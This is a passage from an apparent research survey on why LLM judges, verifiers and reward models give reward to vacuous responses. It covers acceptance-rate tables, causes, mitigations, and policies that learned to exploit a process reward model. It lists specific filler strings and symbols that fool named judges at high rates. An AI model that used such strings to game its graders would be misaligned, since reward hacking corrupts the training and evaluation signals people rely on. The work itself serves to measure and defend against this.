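| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 |

GPT-4o and o1 made the most errors on GSM8K's easy arithmetic and the fewest on AIME. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics, with error rates of 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. A developer who tested Claude only on general questions would have found an error rate below 3%. They might then have used it to train a policy on competition problems, where it accepted a blank answer more than half the time.

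Filler becomes a problem in training when it earns more reward than a real attempt, so a low acceptance rate on hard questions can be more dangerous than a high rate on easy ones. Before training, the Qwen2.5-7B policy of Huang and colleagues solved 88.2% of GSM8K and 0.3% of the 2024 AIME. If a judge again accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a real attempt earns an average of 0.84 on GSM8K and about 0.05 on AIME. If the judge also accepts filler as often as GPT-4o does, "Let's solve this problem step by step." earns 0.54 on GSM8K, which is less than a real attempt. On AIME it earns 0.15, almost three times as much as a real attempt.

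### Close variants of the openers

The ten strings aren't special. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on six short phrases similar to the three English openers, and all six passed on some questions. These are the rates for each phrase on two of the five sets, in per cent:

| Response | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's do this step by step." | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| "Let me solve it step by step." | 42.8 | 35.9 |
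| "Solution:" | 36.6 | 30.4 |
| "mental process" | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| "The solution" | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| "Thought experiment" | 4.8 | 7.9 |

On GSM8K, the six new phrases averaged 26.3%, compared with 38.3% for the three original openers. The most effective new phrase, however, came within four points of the highest rate GPT-4o had shown on any set.

Wording also affected the acceptance rate in ways that would be hard to predict. GPT-4o accepted "Solution" on 40.1% of GSM8K problems but "The solution" on only 7.6%. No static test can cover every phrase, so a judge's real worst rate may be higher than the worst rate the test finds. During training, a policy produces far more phrases than any test list contains.

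### Symbols and gibberish on competition problems

Huang and colleagues built their static test after seeing their own policy collapse into symbols and random characters. They took 471 problems from DeepScaleR, the set they had used for training, and wrote 13 kinds of response designed to trigger errors. Most contain claims of correctness or instructions to the judge, but two are vacuous. One, which the researchers call "empty symbols", consists of single characters such as a comma, brace, hyphen or asterisk. The other is gibberish, a string of 1,000 random characters.

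For each problem, they drew one response of each kind at random. The rate for empty symbols is therefore an average over several characters, and the rate for a single character can be much higher, as it was for "{" with their fine-tuned verifier. With 471 problems, one acceptance changes the rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

The researchers used two prompts. The one for models not trained as verifiers included the reference answer and the response but not the question, and it had an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, "e.g., a random string". The one for trained verifiers also included the question, but it didn't mention nonsensical answers.

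| Judge | Trained as a verifier? | Empty symbols accepted (%) | Gibberish accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No | 44.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | 29.7 | 9.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier | Yes | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | No | 18.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 5.9 | 18.1 |
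| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Yes | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Alibaba's mathematics-specialised versions of Qwen2.5 accepted symbols much more often than the ordinary versions of the same size. The rates were 44.4% against 3.4% for the smallest pair, 29.7% against 8.3% for the middle pair, and 18.9% against 0.4% for the largest. Each pair saw the same prompt and the same kinds of response, so skill at solving mathematical problems evidently doesn't make a model better at rejecting non-answers to them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted about a fifth of the random strings, although its prompt instructed it to reject them.

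xVerify-3B-Ia, the discriminative verifier, accepted one symbol in 471 problems and no gibberish. The smaller xVerify-0.5B-I accepted one of each. Both saw the question, so they did not owe their low rates to the shorter prompt.

### A conflict between the two tests

Qwen2.5-72B looks like one of the safest judges available in this test, but one of the worst in Zhao's. It accepted two of the 471 symbols (0.4%) in this test. In Zhao's, it accepted a full stop on 78.6% of the MATH problems, a comma on 77.3% and a colon on 86.6%.

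Differences in the symbols or the problems can't explain such a gap. Both lists include the comma, and if Qwen2.5-72B had accepted commas 77% of the time in Huang's test, commas alone would have produced far more than two acceptances. The problems are also similar. DeepScaleR draws on the AIME and other competitions (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, 2026), and in Zhao's test Qwen2.5-72B accepted the three symbols on almost half of the AIME questions.

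Both tests included General-Verifier, and their results for it roughly agree. In Zhao's test, it accepted the three punctuation marks an average of 3.7% of the time on MATH and 1.9% on AIME. In Huang's, it accepted the empty symbols 5.9% of the time. Its prompt included the question in both tests, unlike Qwen2.5-72B's, so the difference in prompts probably explains the conflicting results for Qwen2.5-72B. A developer who changes a judge's prompt therefore can't assume that its old false positive rate still holds.

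### Benchmarks and judges in 2026

Tests of verifiers on ordinary answers are still much more common than tests on empty ones. *AutoVerifier* (2026) builds a verifier from code modules and calls GPT-5.4-Mini when none of them produces a verdict. It uses four benchmarks from 2025: VerifyBench, VerifyBench-Hard, SCI-VerifyBench and VerifierBench. VerifierBench is the set in which Liu and colleagues labeled some responses Invalid.

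VerifyBench can't contain many vacuous responses like those Zhao's group tested, because Qwen2.5-72B gets only 5.7% of the benchmark's items wrong. The model accepted two-thirds of the vacuous responses in Zhao's test. If it did the same on VerifyBench, such responses could make up at most about 8.5% of the benchmark, even if they caused all of the model's errors.

Aggarwal and colleagues built a newer benchmark, Principia VerifyBench, from the real answers of two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, to graduate-level problems. They selected 200 answers on which a rule-based checker, Math-Verify, and a language model, o3, gave opposite verdicts. Math-Verify had accepted half of these and o3 the other half. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both agreed. The human verdict matched o3's in 94.05% of them.

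This is a good test of whether a judge recognises the same formula in two notations. The sample could have included an empty answer that o3 wrongly accepted, since Math-Verify would have rejected it. But the researchers added no empty answers, and capable models rarely produce them when trying to solve a problem, so the 94.05% figure is not evidence of how o3 judges a response that is only a colon.

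*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests software agents on professional engineering tasks, checked its verifiers with 21 empty deliveries. The verifiers rejected all 21. They also rejected reports that stated results without the files to support them. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A verifier that accepted 13% of empty deliveries would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 21. These verifiers also check work produced in engineering software, which is a different task from comparing a short written answer with a reference.

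Searches found no false positive rates on vacuous responses for judges released in 2026. The newest general-purpose model in either static test is the May 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet. Researchers have since moved to other judges. Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to reward their policies and o3 to evaluate them. Zhao's and Huang's tests include neither of these models, nor GPT-5.4-Mini.

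Newer judges may well be more robust, but a later release date alone is weak evidence of that. Claude 4 Sonnet is newer than GPT-4o and o1, and it accepted more filler than either on MATH and AIME. A developer can measure a new judge's acceptance rate with the prompt and the kind of questions that training will use. Testing ten filler responses on each of 300 questions takes only 3,000 short verdicts and no human labels. If the judge never accepts a particular response in 300 attempts, its true acceptance rate for that response on similar questions is probably below 1%.

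## Why do judges that hold the correct answer accept an empty one, and can prompting prevent it?

If a response is only a colon, the verifier's prompt still contains a question and a matching reference answer. A judge that checks whether the reference answers the question, instead of whether the response matches the reference, would therefore return YES.

A judge may accept an empty answer such as "Sure" because the answer contains nothing to compare with the reference, so the judge evaluates the reference itself. A wrong but relevant answer, such as the wrong author of a book, would give it something to compare. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) offered this guess in *Judging the Judges* after testing eleven language models as judges on 400 trivia questions. They replaced the real answers with "Yes", "Sure" or a repetition of the question. The judges mostly rejected the repeated question,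 but some accepted "Yes" and "Sure". Llama-2-70B accepted many of these answers, although it agreed with people fairly well on real ones. The researchers said that finding the cause would need further research.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a more specific version. They noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution instead of the response. They rarely saw other models do this explicitly, but they suspect the same behavior explains why the largest Qwen2.5 models accept so much filler.

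If this is right, a judge should accept less filler on questions it can't solve, because its own solution would then differ from the reference. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 fit this prediction, accepting less filler on AIME than on GSM8K. But LLaMA3-70B accepted slightly more on AIME, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted six times as much. LLaMA3-8B accepted 82.0% of the filler on AIME while giving only a one-word verdict, although it is very unlikely to solve many competition problems without writing out the steps.

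Thakur's version fits the LLaMA results better, because a judge can find an answer plausible without solving the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a reference such as 204 looks reasonable to a judge that can't check it.

### Removing the question

A judge can't solve a question that it doesn't see. Zhao and colleagues therefore deleted the question from their standard prompt, left the other instructions almost unchanged, and repeated the test with two Qwen2.5 models. These are the average false positive rates over the ten vacuous responses, in per cent:

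| Questions | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

When the question was removed, Qwen2.5-72B accepted no vacuous responses on GSM8K or AIME. Most of its errors on mathematics therefore depend on the question being present. If the model had a general tendency to answer YES to empty responses, it would have kept accepting them without the question.

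The experiment is weaker evidence that the judge solves the question, because deleting the question also stops the judge from finding the reference plausible as an answer to it, shortens the prompt, and makes the mismatch between ":" and "18" more obvious. Zhao and colleagues cite the especially large effect on big models as support for their explanation, but the effect is larger only in percentage points. Averaged over the five sets, the rate fell by 83% for Qwen2.5-72B and by 85% for Qwen2.5-7B, which, under their explanation, doesn't solve the question itself.

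Self-solving also can't explain the errors that remain on NaturalReasoning, where Qwen2.5-72B had no question to solve but still accepted "Solution" 62.4% of the time and a colon 61.7% of the time. The reference answers are often long, so perhaps the judge can tell that they are sensible without knowing the question. But Multi-subject RLVR also has long reference answers, and the rate on that set fell to 4.9%.

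A sharper test would keep the question and replace the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that compares the reference with its own solution should reject the filler on any question it can solve. A judge that only checks whether the reference is plausible would still accept much of the filler, as long as the wrong answer looked reasonable.

Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt when grading mathematics, but advise caution in other domains. For example, if the reference answer is "B" and the response gives the text of option B, the judge needs the question to see that they match. They measured only false positives in this experiment, so it doesn't show how many correct answers a judge would reject without the question.

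### Why the two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-72B

The missing question also explains why Qwen2.5-72B looked so unsafe in one static test and so safe in the other. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues explain that they left it out for untrained verifiers "to reduce overthinking". The appendix names models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but Qwen2.5-72B was untrained too, so it presumably received the same prompt. The two prompts differ in several ways:

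| | Standard prompt in Zhao and colleagues | Prompt for untrained judges in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question included | Yes | No |
| Name for the response | "Solution Process" | "Extracted Answer" |
| Order | Response, then reference | Reference, then response |
| What to reject | Unclear, incomplete or ambiguous solutions | Answers that are not equivalent or are nonsensical |
| Output | YES or NO only | Verdict in a box, with room for reasoning before it |

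The first difference, whether the prompt includes the question, had a large effect in Zhao's experiment. With the question included, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the three punctuation marks an average of 80.8% of the time on MATH and 47.9% on AIME. Without it, the averages were 3.8% and zero. Huang's group, which left the question out, found 0.4% for a similar list of symbols on competition problems, so the missing question alone accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. Their result is a good estimate for a developer who also leaves the question out, but far too low for one who includes it.

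But leaving the question out doesn't make every judge safe. Using Huang's prompt, Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems. Under Zhao's prompt without the question, the same model accepted it on 12.1% of the MATH problems and none of the AIME ones. Neither prompt contained the question, so the difference must come mainly from the other wording, how much room the judge had to reason, or the choice of problems.

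Few rates have been published for judges released in 2026, but Lyu and colleagues report them for two open models, again using Huang's prompt without the question. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems and "Thought process:" on 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B never accepted "{" and accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%. A newer model can therefore accept a lone symbol on most problems even without seeing the question, though a closely related model rarely accepted either response.

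A transcript in Huang and colleagues suggests how this can happen. The problem was to compute 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the response was "{". The group's fine-tuned verifier described the response as a set containing one element, 0.3, and concluded that this set was equivalent to the number 0.3. The verifier was given the question, but its reasoning included no arithmetic. It had copied the missing answer from the reference into the response, an error a judge can make with or without the question. The researchers chose this example, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

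### Why larger judges can be worse

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted filler least often. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low again at 7 and 14 billion, and rose once more at 32 and 72 billion. This pattern appeared in all five sets of questions.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the smallest model compares the text literally and rejects anything that looks different. They think models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters can detect a rough similarity in meaning but can't check the details, so they accept too much. Models of 7 to 14 billion can compare answers properly, and the largest ones solve the question themselves.

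This is a hypothesis about one family of models, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. The smallest model's low error rate means little, because its agreement with people on ordinary answers was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.10). The boundary between the second and third stages isn't visible on ordinary answers. The 3-billion-parameter model, supposedly a crude judge, scored 88.4% on VerifyBench, and the 7-billion-parameter model, supposedly a careful one, scored 89.1%.

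The last stage has some independent support. When Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 without showing it the question, the rise at the largest sizes almost disappeared. Averaged over their 13 kinds of misleading response, the acceptance rate was 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion, 2.2% at 14 billion, 2.6% at 32 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. We would expect this if the largest models go wrong because they use the question. But most of these responses contain claims of correctness or instructions to the judge, so the two curves don't measure quite the same weakness.

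Zhao and colleagues use their curve to recommend mid-sized judges. That advice is reasonable for Qwen2.5 but doesn't hold for LLaMA3, where the smaller model accepted almost as much filler as the larger one.

### Written reasoning and majority votes

An obvious remedy is to make the judge explain its comparison before giving a verdict, which would presumably expose the missing answer. Zhao and colleagues rewrote their prompt to request step-by-step reasoning, sampled five judgments per response at a temperature of 0.2, and took the majority verdict.

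The overall rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but for Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On the general questions, three of the four judges tested improved. Qwen2.5-72B improved most on Multi-subject RLVR, where its rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. The results on mathematics were very different. This table gives the average rates in per cent, before and after the change:

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
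|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |

With written reasoning, all four judges accepted the most filler on grade-school arithmetic and the least on AIME. Only Qwen2.5-72B had shown that order before. This is good evidence that judges solve the problem themselves when they can write out their work. The judge returns YES on an easy problem because its own answer is right and matches the reference, but on a hard problem its answer is usually wrong, so it sees a mismatch and returns NO.

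The rates at which Qwen2.5-7B accepts filler even resemble the rates at which it solves the problems. Huang and colleagues found that the base version, before instruction tuning, scored 88.2% on GSM8K, 64.6% on a 500-problem sample of MATH and 0.3% on the 2024 AIME. As a judge that reasons, the instruction-tuned version accepted filler on 87.6%, 51.6% and 4.2% of the corresponding sets. The match could be a coincidence, since the models and test questions aren't identical. LLaMA3-70B, by contrast, accepted filler on 57.4% of the AIME questions, probably more than it could solve. A better check would record, for each question, whether the judge can solve it and whether it accepts the filler.

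Majority voting could not have caused the increases. Suppose that a judge accepts a certain piece of filler on a certain question with probability $p$ each time. If the five samples are independent, the majority accepts it with probability

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

This is about 0.16 when $p$ is 0.3 and about 0.84 when $p$ is 0.7, so voting removes occasional errors and reinforces frequent ones. A single verdict at temperature 0 is already the more probable one, so for a judge that outputs only one word, a vote would nearly always give the same result. The increase from 12.8% to 87.6% must therefore come from the reasoning. Voting can't reverse that increase either, because a judge that solves an easy problem correctly once will usually do so all five times.

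### Why an instruction was not enough

Both versions of Zhao's prompt, with and without written reasoning, included an instruction to reject incomplete solutions. That instruction only helps if the judge assesses the response. If the judge assesses the reference instead, or fills in the missing answer, it finds nothing incomplete to reject.

General-Verifier's default prompt, which Zhao and colleagues reproduce, is even more direct. It tells the model not to solve the question itself, yet the model accepted a blank response on two-thirds of the MATH problems. The prompt contributes to this because it opens with a conflicting instruction. Its system message, a standing instruction that precedes the task, tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, which is how developers usually prompt a model to solve a problem.

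Omni-Judge uses a different safeguard, which is to copy out the student's final answer before judging whether it matches the reference. A blank response has no final answer to copy, but Omni-Judge still accepted blanks on 49.4% of the MATH problems. The extraction step can't prevent this if the judge can write an answer that isn't in the response.

Leniency, the tendency to return "correct" when the comparison fails, probably contributes but can't be the whole cause. Thakur and colleagues model a judge as giving the correct verdict with probability $P_c$ and, in the remaining cases, returning "correct" with probability $P_+$. For Llama-3-70B they estimated $P_c = 0.87$ and $P_+ = 0.90$ on trivia answers, so it should accept a wrong answer with probability $0.13 \times 0.90$, or about 12%. In Zhao's test the same model accepted 80.6% of the vacuous responses. If $P_+$ were still 0.90, $P_c$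 would have to be only about 0.10 to produce that rate. The calculation is rough because the questions and prompts differ, but it suggests that the judge fails to compare the response with the correct answer far more often when the response is empty. Leniency then turns most of these failures into rewards.

Longer instructions may not help much. Thakur and colleagues compared four prompts of between 45 and 301 tokens, the longest of which included detailed guidelines and examples. GPT-4 Turbo and the two largest Llama 3 models agreed with people about equally well under all four, and slightly better under the longer ones. The weaker judges agreed less with people as the guidelines got longer. These tests used ordinary answers, so they don't measure how guidelines affect the scoring of filler. Zhao and colleagues never ran their prompt without the instruction to reject incomplete solutions,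 so that instruction may have prevented some errors, even though many remained.

### Verifiers that only give a verdict

The xVerify models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, the only discriminative verifiers in Huang's test, accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of misleading responses on average across 13 kinds. General-Verifier and the group's own fine-tuned verifier, which both reason before giving a verdict, accepted 7.7% and 18.8%. Lyu and colleagues later tested the smaller xVerify on 14 strings, including "Thought process:", which was not on Huang's list. It accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems.

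Huang and colleagues offer two reasons for this robustness. The first is that a generative verifier has to write text before it decides, and filler can disrupt that text, whereas a discriminative verifier decides without writing any. In one of their transcripts, the fine-tuned verifier restated its task, copied out part of a random string, stopped reasoning, and declared the string equivalent to the reference. The second reason is that a model trained only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones may learn to ignore irrelevant features such as style. A model that also learns to write explanations has a much larger set of outputs to model, and may pick up accidental associations between wording and verdicts.

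Two models from one family are weak evidence for a general rule, since the training data their developers used could explain their robustness. Zhao's results show that omitting written reasoning isn't enough by itself to make a judge robust. Under the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-72B and the LLaMA3 models also gave only a one-word verdict, and they accepted most of the filler.

Training to give direct verdicts seems to matter more. Multi-sub RM learned from YES or NO verdicts and outputs nothing else, so it is in effect another discriminative verifier, although Zhao and colleagues class it as generative because it is a language model that writes its verdict as a word. It accepted 1.1% of the filler, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was built from, accepted 12.6%. Multi-sub RM and xVerify have different developers, so the robustness isn't unique to xVerify. However, Multi-sub RM still accepted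 some blanks, and it was given a different prompt from Qwen2.5-7B. To isolate the effect of written reasoning, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same questions and verdicts, one with explanations and one without.

Policies trained against xVerify, a discriminative verifier, have not learned to exploit it so far. That makes this type of verifier a sensible first choice, but it may miss more correct answers. Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on responses that a rule-based checker had not accepted, where correct answers are hardest to recognise. General-Verifier recognised 86% of the correct answers, the larger xVerify model 78% and the smaller xVerify model 62%.

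### Rules first, model second

Huang's hybrid verifier uses a small reasoning model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This improves recall because the two miss different correct answers. On DeepScaleR, the checker alone recognised 93.5% of correct answers. The model alone recognised 77.4%, as it tended to overthink simple cases. Together they recognised 96.8%, and 98.6% of the answers they accepted were correct. Adding the model lengthened training by 25.7%.

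The design offers no protection against empty answers. If the rules accept a piece of filler at rate $f_R$ and the model accepts what the rules reject at rate $f_M$, the hybrid accepts the filler at rate

$$f_H = f_R + (1 - f_R)f_M.$$

When the response is a blank or a colon, $f_R$ is practically zero, so $f_H = f_M$ and the hybrid is exactly as vulnerable as its language model. The high precision on DeepScaleR doesn't reveal this weakness because that test set contains few empty answers.

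A developer could require both the rules and the language model to accept a response. That would block the filler, but it would also reject every correct answer that the rules fail to recognise, and the language model was added to accept those answers. A better option is a separate rule that checks, before the model sees a response, whether it contains an answer. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judge received whatever the policy had boxed as its final answer, or the end of the response if there was no box. Their filler had no box, so it reached the judge unchanged.

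Rejecting every response without a box would have blocked that filler while rejecting few correct answers. Lyu's group compared a separate checker, which looked only at boxed answers, with their own reading of 200 responses. The two sets of verdicts differed on five, all correct answers that the policy had failed to box. A policy could still learn to put "{" in the box. If the reference is a number, another rule can require the box to contain a number too. That doesn't work for questions with answers in prose, where a program can't easily distinguish an answer from a reasoning opener, so the judge model has to reject the filler itself.

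## Why do reward models without a reference answer score filler highly?

A preference reward model can't confuse the response with a reference answer, because it isn't given one. Most of these models don't generate reasoning either, so if they score filler too highly, the cause is what they learned from pairs of responses.

### What comparisons leave open

Most preference reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_w$ and $y_l$ be the preferred and the rejected response in a pair. As Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, the probability of that preference is

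$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 3 points higher, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05.

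The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, so no particular score means "worthless". The loss also has no term for kinds of responses that never appear in a pair. The reward model still scores them, using the features they share with responses in the training data.

A toy reward model with three features shows how this can favour filler. Each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not:

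$$r = 2 \cdot \text{fluency} + 1 \cdot \text{on-topic} - 3 \cdot \text{visible error}$$

| Response | Fluency | On-topic | Visible error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Honest attempt with an error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluent filler | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Opener that restates the question | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This model ranks the correct answer above the flawed attempt with probability 0.95, so it would do well on a test made of such pairs. But it also ranks fluent filler above the flawed attempt with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, because filler makes no claim and so can't contain a visible error. An opener that restates the question gets the same score as the correct answer.

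A policy that solves a share $p$ of the questions would score $3p$ on average by attempting them. Fluent filler always scores 2, so it scores higher on average whenever the policy solves fewer than two-thirds of the questions.

The training data may not determine these weights. Suppose every pair contains a correct answer and a flawed attempt, both fluent and on topic. The fluency and on-topic features then cancel, and only the error weight affects the loss. A second model that gives the on-topic feature a weight of 4 instead of 1 would score the correct answer 6, the flawed attempt 3 and the fluent filler 2. It has the same loss as the first model on every pair, but it ranks the filler last. Whether training produces the first model or the second depends on the pretrained model and the details of the training procedure.

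Even the second model can't distinguish the correct answer from the opener that restates the question, because none of its features records whether the response contains an answer. A real reward model has far more features and may well have one that does. But training is unlikely to give that feature much weight unless some of the training pairs include responses without an answer, so developers add such pairs.

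### How much of the score ignores the prompt

In ordinary preference data, each response appears only with its own prompt. A reward model can therefore fit many of the pairs from the responses alone if the preferred ones share a trait. *RRM* (2024) gives the example of a dataset where 80% of the preferred responses are the longer ones. A model that only counts tokens would be right 80% of the time. *RRM* also argues that standard training can't always distinguish a trait that causes a preference from one that merely accompanies it.

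Both responses in a preference pair usually address the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a decoder that links responses to prompts. The decoder distinguished preferred responses from stylistic rewrites of them with up to 87.7% accuracy, but its accuracy at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses stayed near chance (50%) regardless of the amount of training data. If the two responses fit the prompt about equally well, the reward model learns little from the pair about how much fit matters.

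To test whether reward models use the prompt, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They tested four models that score solutions to mathematical problems. These models were trained on labels of correct and incorrect work instead of preference pairs, but they have no reference answer either. A policy generated eight solutions to each problem, and the reward model selected the one with the highest score. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected solutions on four mathematical benchmarks, in per cent. In the last column, the reward model received the solutions with a question from a different problem.

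| Reward model | Policy without selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models still achieved 61% to 89% of the improvement they achieved with it. The Skywork figures are less informative than the others because selection improved those policies by only about two points even with the question.

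Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly check whether a solution is consistent, and that people overestimate how much the models use the question. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because a solution usually repeats the question's numbers, so a model can reconstruct much of the problem from it. The last column also shows that the question affects the scores. With the wrong question, the two Llama models selected slightly worse solutions than the policy produced without selection. When the researchers kept the right question but randomized its numbers, scores on grade-school arithmetic changed even more than with a wrong question.

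Filler such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." is consistent with any question, unlike a solution to a different problem. A reward model that mainly checks for conflicts with the question would therefore not penalise this filler. The researchers didn't test filler directly. In their closest test, they deleted all the steps and left only the boxed final answer, which changed the scores more than deleting the question or half of the steps. They measured only the size of the change, so the test doesn't show whether a bare answer scores higher or lower than a full solution.

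Reward models also appear to depend heavily on the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) compares the scores of responses under their own prompts, other prompts and a generic prompt. The match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect on the score, 4 to 18 times that of the response itself. Statistical models given only the response explained 7% to 35% of the variation in reward.

In the toy example's terms, this suggests an on-topic weight well above 1. Gibberish and unrelated stock phrases would then score below an honest attempt. But an opener that restates the task would still match its prompt, as would the reply "a number between 0 and 10" to a counting question. So if preference reward models overrate filler, it is most likely filler that sounds relevant.

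### Scores for every possible one-token response

Ordinary tests of reward models use full-length responses, so they don't show how a model scores very short ones. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and various kinds of white space.

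The highest scores went to words that fit the question. A 2-billion-parameter model scored "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder" highest, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer gave its top score to "freedom". The first model's lowest-scoring tokens included slurs and words about violence, and the second's included fragments of code. Reward models learn mostly from much longer responses, so their ability to pick a suitable word must come largely from pretraining and from what they learned about longer text.

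This is evidence that a reward model's scores on unfamiliar inputs aren't always arbitrary. If they were, random tokens would sometimes have come first. But a model can also carry over the wrong features from training. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words often appear in rejected or unsafe training responses. The words would then get low scores in any context, just as fluency gets a high score in the toy example.

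The researchers also asked for the best and the worst thing ever. The models mostly gave high scores to different words for the two questions, as they should, but a few tokens, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well for both. These are the study's closest examples of vacuous responses, since "depends" avoids the question and "impossible" refuses it. The researchers also used the 2-billion-parameter model to search for high-scoring responses of several tokens to similar questions. Answers that stressed how subjective the question is again scored well for both "best" and "worst", while meaningless strings of code scored badly for both.

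Formatting had a strong effect in that search. "LOVE" on its own scored 4.56 as the greatest thing ever, but the same word surrounded by asterisks, which many chatbots use to mark bold text, scored about 9, even though the asterisks add nothing to the answer. More common words also scored higher in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst", partly because positive words are common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the pretrained model's word probabilities influence the reward. If so, stock phrases would also score higher because they consist of very common words, though the study didn't test any.

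The ten models' rankings often differed. On a list of several thousand things, people and ideas, "unconditional love" came first for five models, but "sports bra" came first for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.55. Models with similar rankings tended to be close together on the leaderboard, and sharing a base model had a small additional effect. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), some of the same researchers trained reward models under controlled conditions to study what they inherit from their base models. Given the differences in rankings, a developer who has measured how one reward model scores filler can't assume that a similar model scores it the same way.

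These results provide limited evidence about filler because the prompts called for one-word responses. The experiment would be more informative with questions that need a paragraph of work, since any single-token response to them would be vacuous. It could then compare the best-scoring token with an honest but flawed solution.

### How process reward models come to reward "Thank you."

The evidence of policies exploiting vacuous text is more direct for process reward models. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained policies with one in *Stop Summation*, which presents a training method called PURE. They built the process reward model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained it on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled the individual steps of solutions. It was a strong model for its time, with the best average score yet reported on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution.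 The policies still learned three ways of exploiting it, depending on how the researchers turned its step scores into rewards:

- They wrote only planning steps and never solved the problem.
- They put everything into one extremely long step.
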